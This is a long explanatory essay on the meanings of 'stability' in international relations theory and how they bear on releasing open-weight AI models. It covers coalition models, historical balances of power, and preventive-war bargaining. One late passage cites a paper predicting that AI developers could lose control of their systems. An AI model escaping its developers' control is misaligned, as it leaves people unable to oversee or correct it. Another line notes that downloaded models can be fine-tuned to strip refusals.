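# What "stability" means in a world where many actors hold capable AI

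## What "stable", "multipolar" and "open" mean

In a multipolar world, three or more actors each have enough power that no other actor can dictate to them. The term comes from the study of international relations, where the actors are states and the power is mostly military and economic. It is now also used in arguments about artificial intelligence, particularly about open weights. These are the numerical parameters of a trained model, which its developer publishes so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and change it. Supporters of publication often say that it prevents one company or government from controlling AI, and so helps create a stable multipolar world. Many opponents also want a stable multipolar world, but think that publication endangers it.

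The two sides can agree on exactly what each release will do and still disagree about whether it should happen, because they mean different things by "stable". Suppose two people both put a stable multipolar world at the top of their list. One means that the independent powers survive. She fears that a single government or company will end up giving orders to everybody else, so she favours nearly every release, since each one gives some weaker party a capable model that nobody can switch off. The other means that the powers do not fight. He fears a war between nuclear powers and opposes nearly every release, because he thinks many newly capable actors make such a war likelier and harder to prevent.

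### What should stay stable

Political scientists faced the same problem of defining stability in the 1960s. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer (1964) examined the widely held view that war becomes rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers to many. They defined the stability of a system as "the probability that the system retains all of its essential characteristics", with three further conditions: no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. They defined the stability of an individual state as the probability that it keeps its independence and territory without much risk of having to fight a "war for survival".

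For a system, stability is the probability that all four conditions hold, which cannot be higher than the probability of the least likely one. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that most of a system's members will survive the next fifty years and a 40 per cent chance that it will avoid large-scale war in that time. Its stability is at most 40 per cent, though anyone who looks only at the members' survival will think it very safe. Nobody can use the definition to judge a policy that helps with one condition and hurts another without first estimating how much the policy changes the probability of each, and over what period. The period matters a good deal, since Deutsch and Singer concluded that in the long run even many-power systems destroy themselves.

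A system can also meet one condition for stability while failing another that seems equivalent. In a footnote, Deutsch and Singer cited the historian Arnold Toynbee's account of the Italian city states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. Ten were still enough for a multipolar system, and no one city had taken over the peninsula, but at least six out of every seven had disappeared. The system would probably have seemed less stable to people in Padua, which Venice took in 1405.

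Later readers tended to treat the conditions as one. Frank Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), took Deutsch and Singer's "more stable" to mean more likely to remain in a steady, peaceful state, which combines two properties, steadiness and peace. Kenneth Waltz, Deutsch and Singer's main opponent, used the word just as loosely at first. Waltz founded neorealism, the school that explains the behaviour of states by the number of great powers and the lack of any government above them. By Wayman's account, Waltz argued in the 1960s that a world with two dominant powers was the more stable kind, and his example was the relatively peaceful Cold War. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz still gave the change from a multipolar to a bipolar world as a major reason the postwar peace had lasted.

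Five years later, Waltz changed his vocabulary. According to a reader's 2021 summary of his 1993 article *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, he separated durability from peace (p. 45). On this account, a multipolar system is extremely stable but also prone to war. Several poles will survive almost anything that happens to it; the Second World War was the only exception. A bipolar system is unstable but more peaceful, because each power has fewer others to reckon with. So Waltz still thought bipolar systems were more peaceful, but he now used "stable" to describe multipolar ones.

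The evidence on durability is thin, since it comes from one long-lived European system and one Cold War. But lasting and being peaceful are different things even if Waltz was wrong about which systems last, and he found he had to distinguish them.

Two of the meanings that matter for AI come from this argument. *Survival of powers* means many independent powers persist and none becomes dominant. *Absence of major war* means the strongest actors do not fight each other on a large scale. A third meaning, *plurality of values*, is that many different aims and ways of life keep real influence over the long run. Deutsch and Singer's conditions leave this out unless someone counts it among the system's "essential characteristics". Their units were nations, and a nation can keep its borders and independence while adopting someone else's religion, language and political ideals in place of its own.

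The current debate about world order includes an idea close to this third one. In its account of "multipolarization", the Munich Security Conference distinguishes polarity of power from polarity of ideas. It says that American power and liberal democracy both had little competition in the years after the Cold War, and that both have since lost ground. They could have changed separately, since several great powers could share one creed, or a single power could rule people who hold many. The Conference is mostly concerned with rival states and the orders they promote, so its polarity of ideas is narrower than plurality of values, which also covers people who have no state to speak for them.

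### Three cases in which the meanings come apart

By the middle of the eighteenth century Europe had five great powers: Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia. They fought over the Austrian succession from 1740 to 1748, changed partners, and fought again in the Seven Years' War from 1756 to 1763. From 1792 the others fought France, on and off, for more than twenty years. This is a very bad record on absence of major war. The record on survival of powers is very good, at least for the largest ones, since all five were still great powers when they met at Vienna to settle the peace in 1815. Poland, however, was divided up by Russia, Prussia and Austria in three rounds, and by 1795 none of it was left.

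The Cold War has nearly the opposite record. Writing in 1984, Wayman observed that American and Soviet troops had avoided combat with each other and that no system-wide war had broken out. Soviet pilots did secretly fight American ones over Korea, but neither government let this grow into a war between them. Many other people died in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and elsewhere, in wars that one or both superpowers helped sustain, but the superpowers did not fight each other on a large scale. The record is worse on the survival of powers. Only the two superpowers could confidently refuse each other's demands, Moscow controlled the governments of Eastern Europe, and by the end of 1991 one of the two poles, the Soviet Union, no longer existed.

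The Ottoman Empire had a single ruler, the sultan, under whom Orthodox Christians, Armenians and Jews lived in communities that came to be called *millets*. Their clergy ran courts for marriage and inheritance, and the communities kept up their own schools and charities. Historians disagree about how early this became a formal system, and non-Muslims paid extra taxes and had a lower legal standing. Even so, several ways of life lasted for centuries inside one state, though none of these communities had an army. If "stable" means plurality of values, the empire was stable to some degree, even though it had only one center of power. But the communities depended on the continued tolerance of a government they could not resist, and in 1915 the empire's government deported and killed Armenians in enormous numbers.

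The three meanings are compatible. A world could have many powers, no major wars and a great variety of values at once, and most people who talk about a stable multipolar world presumably hope for that. The cases show only that success on one count is poor evidence of success on another.

### Who the poles are

In international relations, whether a system is multipolar usually depends only on the number of great powers. The Munich Security Conference gives the textbook definition, in which a system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with more than two is multipolar, though in practice scholars tend to require at least four or five. People disagree about which countries qualify today. In the Conference's survey of the G7 countries, Brazil, India, China and South Africa, a majority of Germans saw three great powers and a majority of Indians saw nine. Past systems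 are also hard to classify. Some scholars treat much of the eighteenth century, which had five great powers, as a contest between Britain and France.

Part of the difficulty is that people measure power differently. In his 1993 article, Waltz ranks great powers by a combination of population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. Wayman looks at what power allows a state to do, and defines a bipolar distribution of power as one in which the two dominant states are so far ahead of the rest that they can defend themselves without relying on allies. The definition of a pole at the start of this section is closer to Wayman's idea, because a pole must be able to refuse the strongest actor's demands but need not match its power. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, since a state that can still retaliate after being attacked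 can deter a much richer one and, by Waltz's reckoning, can do so without ruinous military spending.

A state can also have the ingredients of power without being a pole. In 1993, Waltz thought that Japan and Germany might well become great powers, and that a country that could become one but chose not to was an anomaly that time would correct. More than thirty years later, the Munich Security Conference reports a scholarly assessment of both as "latent" great powers, unlikely to make the necessary military investments. Likewise, access to a capable AI model is an ingredient of power, but it does not necessarily make an actor a pole.

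Poles are also easily confused with camps. Wayman measured the concentration of power separately from the way states cluster into friends and enemies. The Second World War had two camps, but power was multipolar because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed each other against the Axis. He thought Europe had moved the other way by the early 1970s, with two dominant powers and looser blocs. Counting two AI "blocs", one American and one Chinese, therefore doesn't establish how many poles there are.

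All of these scholars count states. For Waltz this was a choice made for the sake of building a theory, and he remarked in the same article that tribes, petty principalities, empires and street gangs fight wars as well. In arguments about AI there are four candidates:

- **States** have territory, armies and courts, and can seize a data centre if they want it badly enough.
- **Firms** train most of the leading models, and may hold capabilities that governments need, but they operate under some government's law.
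- **Communities**, whether religious, linguistic, professional or political, often have the most distinctive values to preserve and the least force to preserve them with.
- **Individuals** are the poles that some enthusiasts for open models seem to have in mind, with a powerful system on every desk.

The choice changes the number of poles from a handful to billions. It also changes what an actor must be able to do to count as a pole. A person with a very capable model may be able to cause serious harm, but the police can still arrest him, so he can be dangerous without being a pole.

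### What a release of open weights hands over

A trained language model is a large file of numbers. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model on their own machines indefinitely, without telling the developer. They can also modify it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples they choose, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A hospital can fine-tune a model to improve its grasp of medical records, and a small language community can improve its grammar. Someone else can remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. A licence may forbid this, but the developer has no technical means of recalling the file.

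When a company offers access through its own servers, the customer sends in text and gets text back but never receives the weights. The company can log requests, refuse some of them, raise the price, retire the model or cut off an entire country. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, but only on the company's machines and under its rules. A customer who depends on the service is in a weak position if the company or its government starts making demands. The power to cut people off also lets the company stop a user who is trying to build a weapon, so people who worry about domination and people who worry about misuse are often concerned with the same power.

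A release leaves out most of what it took to make the model, most obviously the computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while running it takes about two per parameter for each token it processes. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as running the finished model on 45 trillion. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that computation for free, but not the machines needed to repeat it. Running the model also takes substantial hardware, because the 140 gigabytes have to sit in fast memory, which is more than one consumer graphics card holds. Serving a whole country takes data centres.

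The developer usually also keeps the training data, the staff and most of the methods, such as how it cleaned the data, which experiments failed, and how it kept a training run from collapsing halfway through. Some developers publish their code and data too, and people often call the result "open source" AI. But the term is used loosely, and many models with that label come with little besides the weights.

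The recipients therefore have a copy of one model as it was when released. A ministry that builds its services on that copy can keep using it without the developer's permission, and no foreign company can turn it off. To get a better model, the ministry must wait for another release, buy access, or find the chips, data and people to train its own. How far it is from being a pole depends heavily on how quickly newer models surpass the one it has.

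## Stability as the survival of many independent powers

People who define stability as the survival of many independent powers mostly worry about mistakes and abuses that nobody else can correct. Governments do terrible things in a multipolar world too, but their neighbours can refuse to join in, and some victims can escape. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled, mainly to the Dutch Republic, England and the German states. He had forbidden them to leave, but he could not make the Dutch send them back. If he had ruled all of Europe, they would have had nowhere nearby to go.

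Rough arithmetic illustrates the argument. Suppose that in any given century each great power has a one in ten chance of falling to a ruler who would ruin everyone he could overpower. If one government runs the world, the chance of general ruin is 10 per cent. If five equal powers share the world and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one falls to such a ruler rises to 41 per cent, so there would be more bad governments. But the chance that three or more fall in the same century, and so outweigh the rest, is under 1 per cent. This assumes that the other powers will resist and that no single government can destroy everybody on its own. Advocates of a common authority usually start by denying the second assumption.

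The traditional name for this arrangement is the balance of power. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, cite a definition from international law, a "just equilibrium" that stops any one nation from becoming "sufficiently strong to enforce its will upon the rest". They complain that the phrase confuses how the world is with how it ought to be. That matters here because it is much easier to show that a balance would be good than that it will last.

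### A model of who survives

Quincy Wright wrote in *A Study of War* that in a balance, every state believes that if it attacked, "it would encounter an invincible combination of the others". *System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) opens with this line and examines whether selfish states would really form that combination. It builds on a model from *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986), in which leaders want as many resources as they can get but also care about their country's survival.

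The model has a fixed total of resources, which can stand for land, money or soldiers. States want these resources and use them to fight. *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, an earlier chapter of the 1989 book, gives only one explicit rule, which is that any state can overcome a weaker one. States can also join forces. A coalition with more than half of the resources is stronger than all the other states combined, so it wins. A state is *essential* if at least one coalition wins with it and loses without it.

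Niou, Ordeshook and Rose then define two kinds of stability. A system has *system stability* when no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has *resource stability* when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others, so no state can gain by taking from another. Their main result about survival is that a state can save itself if and only if it is essential. A system therefore has system stability when every member is essential.

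If three states, A, B and C, have 120, 100 and 80 units, a coalition needs more than 150 of the 300 units to win. No state has that much alone, but any two do, with 220, 200 or 180 between them. All three are therefore essential, and C is just as useful a partner as A, even though A has 50% more units.

But if any two powers can defeat the third, they can also destroy it. Suppose A and B agree to carve up C and finish with 150 units each. C can save itself by giving A 30 units at once, which leaves A with 150, B with 100 and C with 50. A then has everything the war would have brought it and no longer needs B. After that, nobody can usefully attack. A has exactly half the total, so it cannot beat B and C together, and they cannot beat A. B won't help A destroy C, because any further gain would put A above half and able to conquer B as well. A has no reason to help B destroy C if A gains nothing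 from it. C survives, though it has lost more than a third of what it had.

A and B can protect themselves in the same way. If B and C threaten A, A can give B 50 units, and if A and C threaten B, B can give A 30. With more states, one bribe may not be enough. In a system of five states with 60 units each, a threatened state that gave a neighbour everything it had would raise that neighbour to only 120 of the 300 units. It would instead have to split the attackers by offering some of them a better deal.

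System stability guarantees only that every power survives. The original division of 120, 100 and 80 has system stability but not resource stability, since any of the three powers may have to give up territory to survive. The division of 150, 100 and 50 has both kinds of stability.

Another example adds a small state, D, so that the shares are 110, 100, 80 and 10, still totaling 300. D brings A up to 120, B up to 110 or C up to 90, all well short of a majority, and any two of the larger states have a majority without D. So D never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. It cannot save itself with a bribe either, since giving A everything would bring A only to 120. If A absorbs D, the shares become 120, 100 and 80, as in the first example, and every remaining state is safe.

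A small state can be as essential as a much larger one. If two states have 100 units each and a third has 1, the third decides who wins. A state can also stop being essential without losing anything. If A grows from 120 to 200 while B and C stay at 100 and 80, A has more than half of the new total and can conquer both.

Nobody can measure real power finely enough to know that 101 beats 100, and a victor can't take a defeated province's resources as easily as money. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990), which presents a later version of the model, claims only that a balance protects everyone's sovereignty in "at least one world", which it compares to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. The model still shows that states can keep each other alive without friendship, shared values or a government above them, and it shows which states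 the others have no reason to keep alive.

### Poland

Before 1772 Poland was one of the largest countries in Europe, with more than ten million people. But its army was tiny, and any member of its parliament could end a session and void the laws passed in it. Poland had many of the things that make a state powerful, but it could not have changed the outcome of a war between its neighbours.

Russia was then beating the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed by how much land Russia might take. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia, Austria and Prussia would each take a piece of Poland, so that none of them gained too much relative to the others. Diplomats called this compensation. In the model's terms, three essential states protected the balance among themselves by dividing up an inessential one.

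The Poles tried to fix the problem. Their parliament voted for an army of 100,000, and in 1791 a new constitution abolished the single-member veto. Russia invaded the next year. Prussia had signed an alliance with Poland in 1790, but it refused to help and then joined Russia in the second partition of 1793. After a Polish uprising failed, the three neighbours took what was left in 1795. A state that is becoming essential apparently has to pass through a dangerous period when it is strong enough to worry its neighbours but not yet strong enough for any of them to need it.

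The system long outlived Poland. Russia, Austria and Prussia (later as the core of Germany) were all still great powers in 1914. Under Deutsch and Singer's conditions, most members must survive and none may dominate, so the loss of one member does not make a system unstable. Under the stricter definition of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, a system is unstable if any state in it could lose its sovereignty. The looser definition is enough for people who only want to prevent world domination, but people who say that open AI would protect the independence of small countries need the stricter one, or something close to it.

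### How often balances have lasted

Waltz thought multipolar systems were very durable and was confident that they return after they disappear. Hegemony leads to balance, he wrote in 1993, and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". At the time, scholars based nearly all their claims about balancing on modern Europe and the twentieth century. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked at older and more distant systems in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. Three of them also edited *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), a companion volume of eight case studies.

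The cases in the book cover:

- the Near East in the time of Assyria, from 900 to 600 BCE
- the Greek cities and Persia in the fifth century BCE
- the Greek states and the rise of Rome, around 200 BCE
- the Roman Republic's constitution and its empire
- ancient India, from about 600 to 232 BCE
- ancient China up to its unification
- the Americas, from 1400 to 1800
- East Asia, from 1300 to 1900.

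Kaufman and colleagues count a system as balanced if it has two or more poles. They count it as hegemonic if one state dominates most of it militarily and politically, even if a few neighbours hold out, as the Parthians did against Rome. Their standard for balance is generous, since a multipolar world needs at least three poles.

In this account, a state balances only if it is trying to check the power that might come to dominate the whole system. It can make alliances or build up its own strength, including by copying the leader's technology and institutions. A state that sides with the rising power against a local rival is doing the opposite, even if that choice looks sensible to the state itself.

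They report that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Assyria came to dominate the Near East, the Maurya dynasty most of India, and Rome the whole Mediterranean. In China, the state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE. The Greeks did hold off Persia, but the chapter on that war finds that the sea between them was an important barrier.

The threatened states had every reason to resist, but Kaufman and colleagues offer several explanations for why they might fail. Each state would rather leave the burden of resistance to others. States often can't tell which power is the main threat, so a coalition against one may help another to dominate. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, who wrote the chapter on China, stresses that a rising power can buy off its opponents one by one and bribe their officials. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, by contrast, the victim bribes an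 attacker and every state survives.

Copying the leader was also hard because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it, such as a landed aristocracy, and those people resist. So a technique can be available to everyone long before the states that most need it adopt it.

These cases do not settle what will happen to modern states. Most of the conquerors ruled farming societies, where more land meant more food, taxes and soldiers, and scholars disagree about whether conquest still benefits the conqueror. A state with nuclear weapons can also resist conquest without waiting for a coalition. But Europe's own long balance had outside help. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who pointed out that new powers from the edges of the system, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly intervened against whichever state was about to dominate the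 centre. A system that already covers the whole planet can't count on such help, because no new powers remain outside it.

*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009), a review of four books on the balance of power, concludes that they give strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international relations. So a supporter of this kind of stability can reasonably say that a balance is possible and worth having, but not that it will last without effort to maintain it.

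### Buterin's proposal to spread control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in his essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) for deliberately maintaining checks on power both within and between government, business and mass movements. All three do things that people need, but he thinks people are right to fear any of them that gets too strong. Companies can take each other's customers, for instance, and courts can restrain ministries. A government can break up a monopoly, and a mass movement can vote the government out or boycott a company.

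Buterin thinks that diffusion used to strengthen these checks considerably and now does so less. Employees took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs, and poorer countries copied richer ones. A firm could not sell a product such as a steam engine without revealing something about how it worked, because rivals could buy one and take it apart.

Much modern technology spreads *use* without spreading *control*. People can use an online service all day without learning how it works or being able to change it. A company can therefore have a billion users and still be the only party able to decide what the product does. Power over a technology may not have spread at all, even when the number of users is very large. Buterin adds that rapid growth can make an early lead harder to close, which would make it matter more when control fails to spread.

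He proposes that governments mandate diffusion. Milder rules like this already exist. The European Union requires phones to charge through a common port, so a manufacturer can't tie its customers to its own cable. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. For AI, a government could go further and require developers to publish their methods, or to release a model's weights some time after its launch.

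Somebody has to enforce the mandate, and a government that can make the largest AI company hand over its most valuable asset has a great deal of power itself. It may prefer to take the asset and keep it. In Buterin's scheme, business and mass movements are supposed to check the government, but that only works if they are still strong enough to do so. Enforcement is also harder when a country's leading AI supplier is foreign, because parliament can refuse to let the product in but cannot easily force the company to give up the weights.

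### Whether open weights make a small holder essential

By Buterin's distinction, open weights are much better than a paid service, because the recipient controls its own copy, though not the next model.

A stricter test, from Niou, Ordeshook and Rose's model, is whether the release lets the recipient turn a losing coalition into a winning one. In the earlier example, four states have 110, 100, 80 and 10 units of power. If access to a good AI model is worth some number of units, the total may grow, but a coalition still needs more than half of it to win.

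| Who gains from the release | New shares of A, B, C and D | Half of the total | Is D essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 110, 100, 80, 10 | 150 | No |
| All four gain 20 | 130, 120, 100, 30 | 190 | No |
| All but A gain 20 | 110, 120, 100, 30 | 180 | No |
| All but A gain 90 | 110, 190, 170, 100 | 285 | Yes, it can tip the result for B |
| Only D gains, by 60 | 110, 100, 80, 70 | 180 | Yes, it can tip the result for B and C together |

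When everyone gains 20 units, D becomes three times as strong but is still of no use to any coalition. A larger equal gain would not help, because A and D together start 60 units behind B and C together, and adding the same amount to all four leaves that gap unchanged. This result may not hold if the gain is enormous, since a gap of 60 would then be too small for anyone to risk a war on. If AI multiplies the strength a state already has, the release does even less for D, because doubling every state's strength leaves the proportions unchanged.

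Assuming that the leader, A, gains nothing is probably more realistic, since A trained the model and has had it all along. This helps D, but D becomes essential only if the gift is worth at least 80 units, eight times everything D had before.

The result is very different for states in the middle, because a fairly small release can end one state's domination. Suppose A has 160 units, B has 80 and C has 60. A has more than half and can conquer the others. If A's best model leaks, or a company in A publishes it, and B and C each gain 20 units, the split becomes 160, 100 and 80. A now has less than half, B and C can beat it together, and all three are essential.

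If stability means the survival of many independent powers, the argument for open weights is strongest for countries and companies that are already fairly close to the frontier. They have data centres and engineers, and the weights may be the main thing they lack. The argument is much weaker for small countries and towns, though supporters of openness often apply it to them. Open weights give them better software and a supplier that can't cut them off, but don't make any great power need them more than it did before.

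Being better equipped can still help a small state survive. The simple model leaves this out because it assumes that a conqueror suffers no losses. In the winter of 1939 the Soviet Union attacked Finland, which was far too weak to hold the balance between the great powers. The Finns inflicted heavy losses, and in the peace of March 1940 they gave up roughly a tenth of their territory but kept their independence. A capable AI model might similarly help a small state defend itself, for example by finding the security holes in its computer networks before an enemy does. But the enemy can download the same model and look for the same holes, probably with many more machines to run it on.

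## Stability as the absence of major war

Wars are part of how a balance of power works, since the threat of a coalition against conquerors is credible only if states sometimes form one and fight. The coalitions that stopped Napoleon and Hitler saved many independent states, but millions of people died. People who define stability as the absence of major war think that saving independent states doesn't justify so many deaths, especially now that such a war could be nuclear. They would rather have fewer independent powers if those powers were less likely to fight.

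### Two powers or many

A system of *n* powers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers make one pair and eight make 28. Deutsch and Singer thought that more pairs would make for more peace, because a country's opponent on one issue is more likely to be its partner on another. Egypt and Saudi Arabia, for instance, fought on opposite sides in Yemen in the 1960s, but Wayman points out that their shared hostility to Israel gave them some reason to get along. There are also more outsiders to mediate, as France did in 1968 when it offered Paris for talks between the United States and North Vietnam.

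Their other argument was about attention. In the arms races that the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described, each of two rivals arms in response to the other, so both keep arming. A government with seven rivals can give each one less attention, so it should respond less to any one of them.

But each added pair could also go to war, so the argument depends on how fast the risk within each pair falls as the number of pairs grows. Suppose every power divides its attention equally among its rivals, and set the risk with two powers at 1. The table shows the total risk in two cases. In the first, the risk in each pair is proportional to the attention one power gives the other. In the second, it is proportional to the two powers' attention multiplied together.

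| Powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Total risk if one side's attention is enough | Total risk if both sides' attention is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 4 | 0.57 |

Deutsch and Singer are right about Richardson arms races, which need two participants and so fit the last column. But a surprise attack needs only one hostile government, so if most major wars start that way, eight powers are four times as dangerous as two. Deutsch and Singer also noted that they had left out radical changes in weapons, which is a large omission when applying their argument to AI.

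Waltz thought divided attention was dangerous because a government that has to watch several rivals is more likely to misjudge one of them. In Wayman's account of his argument, the two superpowers were also strong enough to restrain their own allies. When Britain and France sent troops to seize the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States made them withdraw. Germany was in a weaker position in 1914 because it felt surrounded and badly needed Austria-Hungary. It promised to support whatever Austria did to Serbia, and the dispute in the Balkans grew into a world war.

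Richard Rosecrance took a middle view in 1966. According to Michael Haas's summary in *International Subsystems* (1970), he thought that a world of two powers has many crises, no détente, and leaders who will take great risks to expand, while a world of many powers has fewer arms races but more conflicts, with less predictable results. Rosecrance therefore favoured a "bi-multipolar" world, in which two superpowers limit conflicts elsewhere and the other powers mediate between the superpowers.

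### What the statistics found

Wayman thought Waltz and his opponents could both be right, because Waltz was mostly talking about how concentrated power is, and Deutsch and Singer about how states group into alliances. He tested this on the major powers (four to eight at any time) from 1815 to 1965. He measured about every five years and counted the system as bipolar in power if the top two states had more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. He measured the size of wars in nation-months, so a war in which three countries fight for ten months counts as thirty.

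By this measure, power was multipolar 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the major powers' wars with other states began in those years. So wars were, if anything, slightly less frequent when power was spread out, but they were also much larger. Three quarters of the wars that began in multipolar years were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of those that began in bipolar years were small. The relationship is somewhat weaker with different cutoffs, but it still holds.

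To measure alliances, Wayman treated powers as one bloc if each had a defence pact with all the others. He then divided the number of blocs and unattached powers by the total number of powers. If three of five powers form a bloc, for example, there is one bloc and two unattached powers, so the index is 3/5, or 0.6. In the twentieth century, less war followed when alliances became looser (a correlation of −0.56), as Deutsch and Singer would expect. In the nineteenth century, more war followed. Wayman suggests that rising hostility may have caused the wars and also led states to leave their blocs to keep their options open, but he could not test this.

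Other studies found nearly the opposite. Haas, who used data from Europe, Asia and Hawaii, concluded that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars". Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that in the twentieth century more war followed when there were more pairs of alliance clusters (a correlation of 0.32), and especially when the number of pairs had risen (0.52). But he counted clusters among all states, so in 1960 a cluster of Finland and Mongolia counted as much as NATO and raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55. The 1950s were among the most multipolar decades by his measure, but the most bipolar since Napoleon by Wayman's.

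Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. The Stimson Center's *Multipolarity is more dangerous than bipolarity for the United States* (2023), which tests the claim in its title and mostly rejects it, notes that some scholars use "stability" to mean the absence of all wars, while others mean only the absence of wars between great powers. Three analyses also classify 1919 differently, one as unipolar, one as multipolar with power evenly spread, and one as multipolar with power unevenly spread.

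The Cold War is the hardest period to interpret. Both leading powers had nuclear weapons for the first time, so nobody can tell whether the weapons or bipolarity kept the peace. The Stimson Center thinks multipolarity may bring more small wars but a lower risk of great-power war. That is nearly the opposite of Wayman's result, and it rests more on theory than on a count of wars. Wayman's evidence is better, but even his strongest correlation accounts for less than a third of the variation in war, so the number of powers is a poor guide to whether any two of them will fight.

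### Why a declining power might attack

War destroys things, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose one state would win a disputed territory with probability 0.7, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. The stronger state can expect 0.6 of the territory's value from war, and its opponent 0.2. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states still fail to agree on such a division.

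One answer is that states know things about their own strength that they cannot safely reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more about both armies. But Russia would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of its forces without proof, and Japan might have ruined its war plan by explaining it to prove them.

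The other answer applies even when states have complete information. Two states may both prefer a bargain to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which is called a *commitment problem*. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to.

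A state may start a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. In the spring of 1914, the German chief of staff reportedly argued for fighting soon because Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows when this reasoning makes war unavoidable between rational states.

Suppose an older power and a rising one are dividing something worth 1 in each of ten periods. The older power would win a war today with probability 0.7, but its chance falls to 0.4 from the next period on. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 0.1 a period because of the war. If the older power fights now, it can expect a total of 10 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 6.0.

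The rising power could try to prevent an attack by giving the older power everything today. In each later period, it would give only what the older power could get by fighting then, which is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Peace would be worth 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 to the older power, less than attacking now, so the older power attacks.

The rising power could promise the other side a larger share, but it can't credibly promise to accept less than 0.5 a period itself, because once it is stronger it can get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting. The most it can credibly offer is everything today and half of each later period, or 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. This is less than the 6.0 the other side can get by fighting now, so they fight, although war leaves the two of them with 8 to share instead of 10.

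Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is the total to be divided minus the combined amount the two sides could secure by fighting. In the example, the amount the rising power can secure increases from 2 to 4.5, and this shift of 2.5 exceeds the surplus of 2.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size:

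| How the older power's chance of winning changes | Value of fighting now | Most it can get from peace | Can they avoid war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.7 to 0.4 in one step | 6.0 | 5.5 | No |
| From 0.7 to 0.5 in one step | 6.0 | 6.4 | Yes |
| From 0.7 to 0.4 in three equal steps | 6.0 | 6.5 | Yes |

In the last row, the older power ends up as weak as in the first row, but the rising power stays weak for longer. It can hand over everything for three periods before it is strong enough to insist on half.

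This probably doesn't explain many wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call economic shifts of the necessary size and speed "exceedingly rare". States also sometimes let a rival grow stronger without attacking it. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem unless it destroys one of the states, which seldom happens. After an ordinary defeat, the rising power can rebuild, and the older power may soon face the same choice. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, Iraq expanded its nuclear program and continued it in secret. If victory lasts only a few periods, attacking is worth much less than 6.0.

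### Would AI make a leader unbeatable?

AI could cause the kind of shift that Monteiro and Debs consider rare. If a leading state were about to build systems that could disarm its rivals, a rival with a strong army and a weak AI industry might prefer to fight before those systems were ready. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) predicts that if overwhelming AI-based advantages are possible and states do not cooperate to prevent them, one superpower will dominate the world, a trailing superpower will attack first, or the developers will lose control of their systems.

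Fearon himself is more sceptical. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to end states' vulnerability to nuclear attack. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, with no realistic way to test the whole plan. Even a near-perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a state could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

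If Fearon is right, even a very large lead in AI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear rival as poor as North Korea. In the example, nuclear weapons stop the older power's prospects from falling very far, so it has no good reason to attack. This reassures only states that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that does. Fearon also warns that AI may weaken some existing nuclear forces, and that the race to restore them could be dangerous.

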